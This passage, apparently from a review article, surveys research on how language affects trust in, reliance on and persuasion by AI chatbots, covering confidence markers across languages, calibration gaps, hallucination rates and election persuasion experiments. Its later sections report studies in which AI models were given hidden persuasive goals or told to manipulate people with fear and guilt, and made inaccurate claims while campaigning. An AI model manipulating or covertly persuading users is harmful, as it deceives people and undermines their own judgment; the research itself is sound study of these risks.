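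Some participants based their opinions of ChatGPT's competence on assumptions rather than on its answers. One had never tried it in Turkish because they assumed it wouldn't work. Another trusted it partly because it relied on English sources and Western technology, so English may have been a source cue here.

When ChatGPT made a mistake in Turkish, one participant blamed the AI, but when it made one in English, they thought, "I must have written it wrong." This suggests how a foreign language could lead to overreliance, since someone who thinks this way may rephrase the question instead of doubting the answer. Another participant considered ChatGPT more reliable in Turkish because they could read its long answers quickly and miss very little. These are individual comments, so they can't show how common either reaction is.

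### Why the two studies can both be right

People can feel that someone is there without feeling close to them. One person Armagan-Bogatekin interviewed said that ChatGPT gave off an arrogant "vibe", a very human quality that doesn't endear it to people. So a chatbot could have more social presence in English but feel warmer in Turkish.

The quality of ChatGPT's replies may also have differed between the two languages. It wrote its own replies in both, and some participants noticed awkward phrasing or grammatical mistakes in Turkish. Participants may have found it more intelligent in English because its English was better. Native English speakers might have formed the same impression, but the study included none.

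Everyone also used Turkish first and asked about a different problem in each language. Armagan-Bogatekin varied the problems so that participants would not get bored, but the order or the topic could have influenced their impressions.

English proficiency could matter too. Participants rated their English from upper-intermediate to native-like, and those who rated it lower described ChatGPT in human terms more often (a correlation of −0.55, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Armagan-Bogatekin attributes this to people with weaker English feeling closer to ChatGPT in Turkish and therefore seeing it as more human.

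However, the count of descriptions of ChatGPT as human combined both languages. People with weaker English may instead have found ChatGPT more human in English, which would fit the results of Saile and Hüttl-Maack. Counting the descriptions separately for each language would test this.

### Trust carried over from one language to another

When people use an AI in two languages, how well it works in one may affect how they judge it in the other. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs*, tested this with 32 people in writing-related jobs who knew English and Spanish. Each person wrote one advertisement for the World Wildlife Fund in each language, and the most persuasive ads earned bonuses. Half the participants started in English and half in Spanish, with equal numbers of native English and native Spanish speakers in each group.

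The writers could use an AI assistant based on Meta's Llama 3.1. On standard tests, the model followed instructions and generated persuasive text better in English than in Spanish. The main measure was how often writers asked the assistant to draft new text.

Writers who started in English did this 28 times for their English advertisement. Those who started in Spanish used the same English assistant but did it only 10 times (*p* = 0.04), and their English advertisements were less similar to the AI's text. For the Spanish advertisement, writers who started in English asked for more drafts than those who started in Spanish (*p* = 0.017), but the two groups' final texts were almost equally similar to the AI's.

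Biswas and colleagues conclude that a poorer experience in Spanish discouraged people from using the English assistant. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the writers who started in English readily used the assistant for their second advertisement. But both comparisons involve the same two groups of 16 people, and the English-first group asked for more drafts in both languages. A few people in that group who liked using AI could have produced the whole pattern. The result would be more convincing with many more writers and with added groups that wrote twice in the same language.

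The researchers consider this carry-over irrational because people should judge the assistant separately in each language. That standard seems too strict for someone who knows little about an AI system, since clumsy Spanish could be a reasonable sign that its English is weak too. But these writers had practised with the assistant in the second language before using it for their advertisement, so they had some chance to correct a false impression.

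Carry-over could cause problems in either direction. If the woman in Izmir got a clumsy answer in Turkish, she might not ask in English, where the chatbot might have told her to see her doctor before stopping her drug. If she was used to good answers in English, she might trust a Turkish answer that left out that advice. Both cases are inferences, because the experiment measured how much people used an assistant, not whether they accepted its mistakes.

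### Donors who thought an AI had written the advertisement

Biswas and colleagues then showed 720 people in the United States the advertisements, some others written entirely by AI, and the WWF's own mission statement. Participants read the texts in their native language, either English or Spanish. Each person received £1.50 to divide between themselves and the charity. The order in which the writers had used the two languages made no difference to donations.

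Readers could not tell which advertisements involved AI. About 57% thought an AI had written the advertisements that people wrote alone, and 54% thought so of those that involved AI. But Spanish-speaking women gave £0.73 on average if they believed an AI had written the text and £0.94 if they believed a human had. Among these women, 23% of those who credited an AI gave nothing, compared with 6% of those who credited a human. The difference was much smaller among Spanish-speaking men, and English speakers showed no such effect.

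Suspecting AI may not have made the women less generous. The researchers asked who had written the text after people had decided how much to give, so women who found an advertisement unconvincing may have donated less and then guessed that an AI wrote it. Everyone read in their native language, so the study also didn't test the effect of using a foreign one.

The AI systems in these studies are old. The writing experiment took place in August 2024 with a small version of Llama 3.1, and Armagan-Bogatekin submitted the interview study in March 2025. The strongest models now perform more evenly across major languages, so their users have less reason to think the models are worse in Spanish or Turkish. Users' expectations may take longer to change, though, especially if they never try the AI in their native language.

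### Chatbots that mix languages

Many bilinguals switch between languages in conversation, and a chatbot that does the same might seem more familiar. *Code-Switching Behaviour of AI Chatbots and Its Effects on Trust* (Wong, 2026), a master's thesis, tested this in Hong Kong, where people often mix Cantonese and English. It randomly assigned participants to ask about public housing using either a chatbot that mixed the two languages or one that did not.

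Participants trusted the chatbot more when it did not mix languages. They also found it more rational, honest and empathetic. Wong suggests that mixing languages clashed with the formality and authority people expect from a professional adviser. The result might be different for a chatbot with a less formal role, such as helping to plan a party.

In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people did a map task with a chatbot that switched between Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed the task when the switching was predictable. When it was random or ungrammatical, as in "la fork" (the Spanish word for fork is masculine, so it should be "el fork"), they enjoyed the task less and were less successful at it.

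In *Beyond Bilingual*, the students from Curaçao and Aruba talked to more recent models, either GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick. They reported being no less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person. They still used mostly English, which the chatbot's opening message in English may have encouraged. When the topic changed from university to local food and culture, the share of messages in Papiamentu, Papiamento or Spanish rose from 15% to 24%. The study did not test whether the students trusted the chatbot's answers more in one language than in another.

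### Which impressions predict reliance?

People don't necessarily rely more on a chatbot that seems more human. The best evidence comes from the experiment on humanlike chatbots mentioned earlier, in which 2,400 people in six countries chatted with versions of GPT-4o in their native language. They then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI in a game.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* reports that people entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (*d* = 0.002), but sent more messages to the most humanlike one (*d* = 0.25). They did not find that version more intelligent or competent, which the researchers think may explain why trust stayed the same. The conversations were about everyday topics such as food, so the result may not apply to medical advice.

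Greater social presence can make people more cautious. In *Conversational Agents with Voice*, an experiment on small loans, giving an assistant a voice increased social presence and trust, but people also felt more observed and invested less. So although Saile and Hüttl-Maack found greater social presence in a foreign language, it might not make people more likely to follow a chatbot's advice.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked people what mental qualities they thought an AI had, then let them revise their decisions after seeing its advice. They found that people who considered the AI more intelligent were much more likely to take its advice, while those who thought it could have experiences, such as emotions, were less likely to.

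*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of university students, similarly found that they had a more trusting attitude toward ChatGPT when they thought it was competent and consistent. How human it seemed did not significantly predict their trust.

Many people in the Turkish interviews found a chatbot more intelligent in English. People who see it this way may accept more of its answers in English, including wrong ones. This is only a hypothesis, because it combines those interviews with a correlation from a study that did not compare languages. The correlation might also arise because people who already tend to follow advice rate an AI as more intelligent, in which case changing the language might affect their ratings but not their decisions.

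Satisfaction is a poor measure of reliance, particularly in a foreign language. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026) had 78 university students learning German complete a speaking task with another person and with an AI. How fluently the students spoke predicted their satisfaction, but how much of the AI's language they picked up did not. A user may enjoy a conversation because they spoke German well, whether or not the AI was right.

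None of these studies shows that social presence, satisfaction or the chatbot's perceived competence in a foreign-language conversation leads to a change in beliefs. To test this, researchers could randomly assign bilinguals to read the same chatbot replies, some of them wrong, in their native language or a foreign one. They would measure beliefs before and after, ask how human and intelligent the chatbot seemed, and record which answers people accepted. They would also need a group with the native and foreign languages swapped, in case the reputation of English caused the effect.

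## Do people rely on wrong AI answers more in some languages?

A wrong answer from an AI is most likely to mislead people when it sounds certain. How often wrong answers sound certain can depend on the language, and so can people's willingness to accept them. Rathi and colleagues measured the two separately and combined them to estimate that, when GPT-4o gave a confident answer, readers were nearly 1.6 times as likely to rely on a mistake in Japanese as in English.

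### What counts as a confident answer?

The researchers had GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 answer 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and add a phrase expressing how certain they were, called a confidence marker, to each answer. For each language, three people rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7. Ratings of 1 or 2 counted as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate and 6 or 7 as strong, and each phrase was given the category that the majority of its ratings fell into.

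Phrases with the same literal meaning were sometimes classed as expressing different levels of confidence in different languages. "I think it's X" was classed as weak in Japanese but moderate in French and German. The German for "it is likely" was classed as weak and the English phrase as moderate, so someone who translates a German answer word for word into English may find it more confident than a German reader would.

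Weak markers made up 4% of GPT-4o's markers in English and 9% in French, compared with 59% in Japanese. In German, 53% of its markers were strong.

Raters did not always agree on how confident a phrase sounded. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Here it was 0.45 for English, 0.44 for French, 0.38 for German, 0.37 for Japanese and 0.26 for Mandarin, which is fair to moderate agreement by the usual labels.

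Raters can agree often and still have a low kappa, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each call 80% of phrases strong and 20% moderate. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so a kappa of 0.26 would mean they agreed 76% of the time. If they used weak, moderate and strong equally often, chance agreement would be 33%, and a kappa of 0.45 would mean they agreed only 63% of the time. This may partly explain the low figure for Mandarin, in which GPT-4o produced very few weak markers. Raters tended to agree on weak markers but disagree about whether a phrase was moderate or strong.

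That disagreement matters because the researchers counted only answers with strong markers as confident. If raters in one language are quicker to call a phrase strong, more doubtful answers will count as confident, and the AI will look more overconfident in that language.

### How often were confident answers wrong?

GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong 11% of the time in English, 15 to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. Across all its answers, it was correct 81% of the time in English and 76 to 78% in the other languages.

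GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong markers than with weaker ones. For the Llama models, the strength of the markers was almost unrelated to accuracy. The smaller Llama model answered 23% of the German questions correctly, no better than guessing among four options, and 77% of its confident German answers were wrong.

The prompts may have contributed to this. Each one included ten sample answers, five certain and five uncertain, in random order, so the samples didn't show the model that it should sound more certain on easier questions. But the sample questions were the same in every language, so this should affect comparisons between languages less.

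### How often did people accept them?

To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because it had too few weak markers. In each language, participants saw 30 of the geography questions described earlier, each with only the opening words of the AI's reply.

The researchers defined overreliance risk as the probability that a confident answer is wrong and the person relies on it anyway:

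overreliance risk = share of confident answers people rely on × share of confident answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o in English, multiplying the reliance rate (66.34%) by the error rate among confident answers (11.26%) gives 7.5%. In Japanese, the same calculation gives 78.91% × 14.85% = 11.7%. So out of 100 confident answers in Japanese, about 15 would be wrong, and people would rely on about 12 of those. The table compares all four languages, and its last three columns divide each figure by the English one.

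| Language | People relied on | GPT-4o was wrong | Risk | Ratio: people | Ratio: AI | Ratio: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.34% | 11.26% | 7.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| French | 54.54% | 15.97% | 8.7% | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| German | 61.90% | 15.42% | 9.5% | 0.93 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| Japanese | 78.91% | 14.85% | 11.7% | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.57 |

The risk was higher in Japanese than in English because people relied on confident answers 1.19 times as often and those answers were wrong 1.32 times as often. In French and German, people relied on confident answers less than in English, but GPT-4o made enough extra mistakes that the risk was still higher. With the smaller Llama model, the risk was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese, mostly because the model was much less accurate in Japanese.

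### Why did hedges protect people less in Japanese?

As noted earlier, people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, probably because Japanese speakers often hedge out of politeness even when they are sure. GPT-4o's frequent hedges in Japanese may therefore not make people more careful.

It can be reasonable to take a hedge less seriously when hedging is common, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a speaker is unsure half the time, and hedges 90% of the time when unsure. If she speaks English and hedges only 2% of the time when sure, she is unsure in 98% of the cases where she hedges (0.90 / 0.92). If she speaks Japanese and politeness leads her to hedge 50% of the time even when sure, the figure falls to 64% (0.90 / 1.40).

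Participants also relied more on answers with moderate and strong markers in Japanese. Politeness might explain this too, since leaving out the customary hedge could make a speaker seem especially sure. But then people should also have relied more on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", and the researchers did not report such an increase.

Plain answers may matter more in everyday use, because chatbots rarely state how sure they are unless asked. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models hedged little and, when asked for their confidence, gave an average of 94% however good their explanations were. People also tend to rely more on plain answers than on strongly worded ones. If a chatbot simply told the woman in Izmir that stopping her drug was safe, she might be less likely to check than if it said it was certain.

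### Weaknesses of the estimate

The researchers dropped answers in which GPT-4o didn't add a marker in the requested format. It used the format in 77% of Japanese answers but only 29% of English ones. If it did so more often on easy questions, its confident English answers would look more accurate than they were. Across the whole exam, GPT-4o got 19% of questions wrong in English and 23% in Japanese, a ratio of 1.20 instead of 1.32. Using that ratio would lower the overall risk ratio from 1.57 to about 1.43.

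The formula also combines error rates from an exam covering 57 subjects with reliance rates from geography trivia. People may rely on an AI more for the capital of Malawi than for a question about their own work or health.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. This had to be true in the experiment because participants never saw the answers. In real use, some wrong answers look implausible. If people relied on 40% of wrong Japanese answers and 86% of right ones, they would still rely on about 79% overall, but the risk would be 5.9% instead of 11.7%. The risk could also be higher than estimated if the AI makes most of its mistakes on topics that people know little about.

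The formula also leaves out how often the AI sounds confident. Strong markers made up 42% of GPT-4o's markers in English, 53% in German and at most 41% in Japanese. For every 100 answers with a marker, people would therefore rely on about three confident wrong answers in English, five in German and at most five in Japanese. Including the hedged wrong answers that people relied on would probably raise the Japanese figure most.

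The reliance rate for strong markers is based on only five phrases per language, so an unusually persuasive phrase could have affected it. The English rate is an average across all three groups of bilinguals. However, a comparison within the Japanese group also found that the same people relied more on confident answers in Japanese than in English.

Finally, the study cannot show a foreign language effect. Participants rated their proficiency as advanced or better, but the analysis did not separate those who grew up with English from those who learned it later. The higher reliance in Japanese could reflect the conventions of Japanese, or a difference between using a native and a foreign language.

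### Are current models still less accurate outside English?

These models date from 2024, and today's strongest models show much smaller differences in accuracy between languages. GPT-4o's score in Japanese was about 95% of its score in English. According to Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.5% of its English score in Japanese, 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. In an earlier version, older Claude models reached 94 to 97% in Japanese and mostly 76 to 80% in Yoruba, with one model at 53%. The two versions used different translations of the exam, so the comparison is approximate, but the translations are unlikely to explain such a large improvement in Yoruba.

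Independent tests also found small gaps between languages. Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language* gives Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google has since replaced, a score of 95 in English and 94 in Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and French. Smaller models still lag in some languages. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5's score in Yoruba is only 87% of its score in English.

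A small difference in accuracy between languages can mean a proportionally larger difference in errors. Suppose a model gets 95% of questions right in English and 99.5% as many in Japanese. It would be wrong 5% of the time in English and about 5.5% in Japanese, or 1.1 times as often. If people still relied on confident answers 1.19 times as often in Japanese, their risk of relying on a wrong answer would be about 1.3 times as high as in English, but still only about 4.3%, compared with 11.7% for GPT-4o. This assumes that confident answers are wrong as often as other answers and that people's habits have not changed. None of these tests measured whether either assumption holds.

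### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A less accurate model can still be safe to use if its confidence is lower too, because people or software can use its confidence to pick which answers to check.

In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to the same questions in English and 13 other languages. The models were trained to choose between options and give a probability for each, for example to decide what a user is asking for. On average, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower outside English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower.

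Software often accepts a model's answer only if its confidence is above a certain threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that 95% of the accepted answers in English were right, then used it unchanged in the other languages:

| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
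| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 10%. With 500 labelled examples per language, the researchers could set new thresholds that brought accuracy back to 94.9%, but the software then accepted fewer answers. To reach 95% in Tamil, it could accept only 60%, compared with 85% in English, and would have to leave the rest to a person or another system.

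On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points. On knowledge questions, confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy (3.3 points versus 6.5). This mismatch is worrying for someone asking about an unfamiliar drug, who can't easily tell when the answer is wrong.

How much accuracy a model lost in Tamil also depended on which model its developers had started from. The eight models built on Qwen3.8, a Chinese open-weight model, lost 13.6 to 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. A model's rank on a mostly English leaderboard only moderately predicted how well it did across all the languages.

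Tests translated by AI may also make the gap look too small. In a study by Du and colleagues, models answered 94.1% of reading-test questions correctly when humans had translated them, 97.7% when an AI had translated them, and 98.8% in English. AI translations may stay closer to the English wording, which these models handle best. Developers who translate an English test with AI could therefore overestimate how well their model works in other languages.

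These results agree with earlier research. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites studies that found worse calibration outside English, especially in languages that have little training data or differ greatly from English. However, Du and colleagues tested models much smaller than the leading chatbots, and measured probabilities rather than the words a reader would see. Their results show that the problem persists in some models released in 2026, but not how large it is in the strongest models.

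### Do models invent more facts in some languages?

Even a very accurate model does not know some answers, and it can then either say so or guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A newer version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, calculates a hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

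Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. The rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. If Astra answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, for example, it would have guessed wrongly on about 24 of the other 40 and mostly admitted that it did not know the remaining 16. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%.

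The test shows that even leading models still guess often, and that how often they guess can vary greatly from model to model. It does not compare human languages, so it can't show whether Astra guesses more in Turkish than in English. If the woman in Izmir asked something neither model knew, Argon would be much more likely than Astra to tell her so, provided it behaved in Turkish as it did on the test.

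Direct comparisons of invented facts across languages are less current and harder to interpret. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* examined six families of open models in 30 languages and found more invented words in languages with plenty of training data. But longer answers can contain more invented words, so a higher total does not show that any given sentence is more likely to be false.

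Asking another AI to check an answer may also work less well in some languages. *Halluverse-M^3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models detect invented content. The models did best in English and worst in Hindi.

A model may also admit its limits more readily in some languages than in others. *One Model, Many Personalities*, a blog post by a product manager, hilaryan, reports that Anthropic found Claude most candid about its limitations in Dutch and most deferential in Arabic. If so, equally accurate answers in two languages could still give readers different reasons to check them, much as GPT-4o's markers did in Japanese and English.

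## Is AI persuasion stronger in one language than in another?

Nobody knows yet whether an AI's arguments are more persuasive in some languages than in others. Researchers don't seem to have published any experiment that randomly assigned bilinguals to use either their native language or a foreign one with an AI that tried to persuade them. The available evidence comes from messages written by people and from experiments in which AI systems argued with people in several countries.

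### Messages written by people

Much advertising relies on emotion, so it might lose some of its force in a foreign language. *Bilingualism and the Emotional Intensity of Advertising Language* (Puntoni, de Langhe and van Osselaer, 2009) reports five experiments that tested this with bilinguals. Slogans and other short texts generally seemed more emotional in people's native language. The difference depended on how often people had come across the words in each language, and was not fully explained by poor comprehension or stereotypes about particular languages. But a slogan that seems more emotional does not necessarily sell more.

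In the Hong Kong vaccine study, by contrast, a message was more persuasive in English because readers trusted English more. Both results could be right if a foreign language weakens messages that appeal to emotion and strengthens those that depend on trust, at least when the language has a good reputation. Someone selling a bone supplement might then persuade the woman in Izmir best by frightening her in Turkish and citing clinical trials in English. This explanation is a guess, because neither study compared the two kinds of message.

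### Elections in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100 and wrote about an issue that mattered to them. They then had a short written conversation with an AI that promoted one of the candidates, chosen at random, and rated their preference again.

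The table shows the final gap between people whose AI promoted one candidate and people whose AI promoted the other. Each Canadian figure is the sum of the average shifts toward each candidate.

| Country | Participants | Gap between groups (points) | Gap when the AI avoided facts | Published sample messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | about 3 | not tested | in English |
| Canada | 1,530 | 9.7 | 4.5 | in English |
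| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 | translated from Polish |

The effect was about three times as large in Poland as in the United States. This is weak evidence that AI argues better in Polish than in English, because the effect was almost as large in Canada as in Poland, and the Canadian sample messages are in English. The samples don't show whether any Canadians used French, but probably too few did to explain such a large effect.

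Voters were probably harder to persuade in the American election. A peer reviewer of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier draft of the paper, pointed out that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics and that people have strong opinions about Donald Trump. Also, half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities rather than their policies. The AI systems differed between countries too, with DeepSeek's model used in about half of the conversations in Poland and a third of those in Canada.

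The Polish experiment shows that AI can be persuasive in a language other than English. The published instructions to the AI are in English, and one version has a blank for the language of the conversation. If the researchers used the instructions as printed, a campaigner could use an AI to persuade Polish voters without knowing any Polish. But most participants were presumably using their native language, so the experiment can't show how persuasive AI would be in a foreign one.

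It is also unclear how guarded participants were. Nature Asia's press release *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) says they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but according to the paper's supplement, the researchers told American participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards. People who know that an AI is campaigning might be harder to persuade in any language.

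### How much of the effect comes from facts?

The first draft the referees read had only American data. One referee objected that it linked persuasion to certain kinds of argument without testing whether those arguments caused it. The Canadian and Polish experiments tested this by telling the AI not to use facts in some conversations. In those conversations, the persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* also reports the Polish figure.

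In Poland, when the AI promoted Karol Nawrocki without using facts, his supporters moved 3.3 points toward his opponent.

These instructions told the AI not to use reasoning or counterevidence as well as facts, and it often fell back on vague praise. One message compared the Canadian candidate Mark Carney to a seasoned ship's captain and then to a skilled gardener. The experiments therefore show that evidence and reasoning persuade people better than metaphors do. They don't show how well appeals to fear or guilt would have worked, because the AI still had to be positive and respectful.

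Much larger experiments also suggest that facts make AI more persuasive. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes research by Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 participants, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, an AI told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points, compared with almost 11 when it was told to present plenty of facts and evidence.

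The accuracy of GPT-4o's claims dropped from roughly 80% to 60% when it was instructed to prioritise facts over tactics such as storytelling. In all three countries, the AI in the election experiments made more inaccurate claims when it promoted the right-leaning candidate.

The amount of information also seems to matter. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people, including 56 elite competitive debaters, in conversations about British policy issues. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

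The researchers then made the AI write roughly as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its advantage disappeared, at least over debaters who had since practised against the AI and studied its replies. They limited length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

If AI persuades people mainly by giving them a lot of information, it might be less persuasive in a foreign language, because people who read it more slowly may take in fewer of its points. But its false claims could be more dangerous there if people are worse at spotting them, as they were with news headlines. Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested this.

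### Manipulation in the UK, the US and India

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two dietary supplements, and rated their opinion from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, and the rest talked to an AI that argued for one side.

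The researchers told one version of the AI to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave a second version the same kind of hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

The table shows how many people switched sides, among those who had started on the opposite side from the cards or the AI. It combines all three countries.

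| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | about 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers also compared countries on four outcomes for each topic: whether people strengthened their original opinion, switched sides, agreed to take a further step such as signing a petition, or committed money. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Fewer than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US were statistically significant.

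These comparisons don't show that AI persuasion works differently in India, because they combine everyone in each country, including people who only read the cards. Suppose that 30% of people in India donated after reading the cards and 34% after talking to the AI, while in the UK the figures were 10% and 14%. The AI would have raised the donation rate by four percentage points in both countries, but a comparison of all participants would still show a large difference between them.

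Testing whether the AI was more persuasive in India would require comparing the gap between the AI's effect and the cards' effect in each country. The published comparisons show only that Indian participants responded differently overall. On policies and supplements, they were less likely than other participants to strengthen their opinion but more likely to take a further step or commit money.

The tasks also differed between countries. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage or the rights of gig workers. Americans considered funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or facial recognition by the police. People may have had firmer views on some issues than on others.

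The role of language is also unclear. The printed materials for India are in English, but the paper does not say which language people used with the AI. If it was English, many Indian participants may have been using a language they learned at school, and there would be no group using Hindi, Tamil or another native language to compare them with. Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that results from one place may not apply elsewhere, but the differences can't be attributed to language.

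### Would emotional distance protect people?

If appeals to fear and guilt are weaker in a foreign language, this protects people most when an AI's influence comes mainly from such appeals.

Akbulut and colleagues had another AI look for eight manipulative techniques in the conversations about public policy. Participants were less likely to move toward the AI's position when the AI had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it had attacked another group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media.

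These are correlations, so the appeals to fear and guilt may not have put people off. The AI might have used them mainly on people who were already resisting its arguments. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, which makes chance findings more likely. The AI that identified the techniques was unreliable on difficult examples, where it agreed with human judgments only 57% of the time.

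Random assignment provides better evidence. Telling the AI to manipulate people raised the share of its replies that contained at least one manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%. But on public policy, about 49% of people switched sides, compared with 46% when the AI had only a hidden goal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the manipulative techniques added little to the AI's persuasiveness in these conversations.

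The Polish election experiment allows a rough estimate of how much emotional distance might matter. The AI normally produced a gap of 9.9 points, and without facts it produced 2.2. If those 2.2 points came entirely from emotion and a foreign language halved them, the total would fall from 9.9 to 8.8 points, leaving the AI almost as persuasive. This assumes that the effects of emotion and facts simply add up.

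This calculation assumes that facts are equally persuasive in both languages. They could be more persuasive in a foreign language, since Mandarin speakers gave more weight to numbers when they read about medical risks in English. We can also infer little from it about an AI that sets out to frighten people, because the AI in Poland did not try to.

Emotional distance may therefore offer little protection against an AI that argues mainly with facts, whether true or false. This is an inference from correlations and from experiments that did not vary the language. If a chatbot cited an invented clinical trial to sell the woman in Izmir a supplement, feeling less frightened in English would not help her recognize that the trial was fake.

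For supplements, however, 55% of people switched sides when the researchers told the AI to manipulate them, compared with 41% when it had only a hidden goal, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Emotional appeals might matter more when people are worried about their health, and if so, a foreign language could protect them more.

But the researchers did not count manipulative techniques in the conversations about supplements, so it is unclear whether fear played a part. Participants also found the AI more knowledgeable and helpful when it had instructions to manipulate them. The version without those instructions may just have been unusually dull, perhaps because Gemini's safeguards made it cautious about health.

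The experiments also left out situations in which emotion might matter most. Akbulut and colleagues mention mental health, companionship and romance as areas for future research. Someone who has talked to an AI companion every day for months may feel guilty about ending the conversation, and might feel less guilty in a foreign language. We can't tell from these experiments, because they used brief conversations with strangers on topics such as farm subsidies.

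### Does it matter where the AI seems to come from?

People might resist a chatbot's arguments if its language made it seem foreign or hostile, much as Ukrainians who preferred Ukrainian were more doubtful of stories in Russian.

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested a more direct signal of origin by telling 403 American adults that they would be talking to either an American AI called DiscoveryAI or a Chinese one called ZhengheAI. Both were really GPT-4o. The AI argued against each participant's position on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

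On a 100-point scale, participants moved about 10 points toward the AI's position on average. The supposed nationality made no significant difference, and the statistical tests favoured no effect over a moderate one. They could not rule out a small effect, and the evidence was weaker for surveillance than for social media. The study had no comparison group that talked to an AI that wasn't trying to persuade them, so part of the 10-point shift might have happened anyway.

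Before the conversation, participants had less confidence in the Chinese AI's honesty and good intentions (*d* = 0.26), though they considered it just as capable. Their doubts did not make its arguments less effective. During a conversation, people may judge an argument by its content and forget who is making it. If so, a language that makes people slightly more or less trusting might not change how much an AI persuades them.

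But a label differs from a language. Participants saw the label in an introduction, while a language is present in every sentence and affects how easily people understand the argument. Everyone also used English, so the supposedly Chinese AI never sounded foreign. And the topics gave people little reason to suspect a Chinese AI of serving China's interests, so an argument about Taiwan might have produced a different result.

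Other signals about an AI do affect persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. People may care more about whether an AI is on their side than about where it was made. In Ukraine, Russian may have suggested a source that was both foreign and hostile, whereas English would suggest neither to most people in Izmir. A language's effect on persuasion could therefore vary between countries, even if the AI made identical arguments.

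### Influence campaigns in several languages

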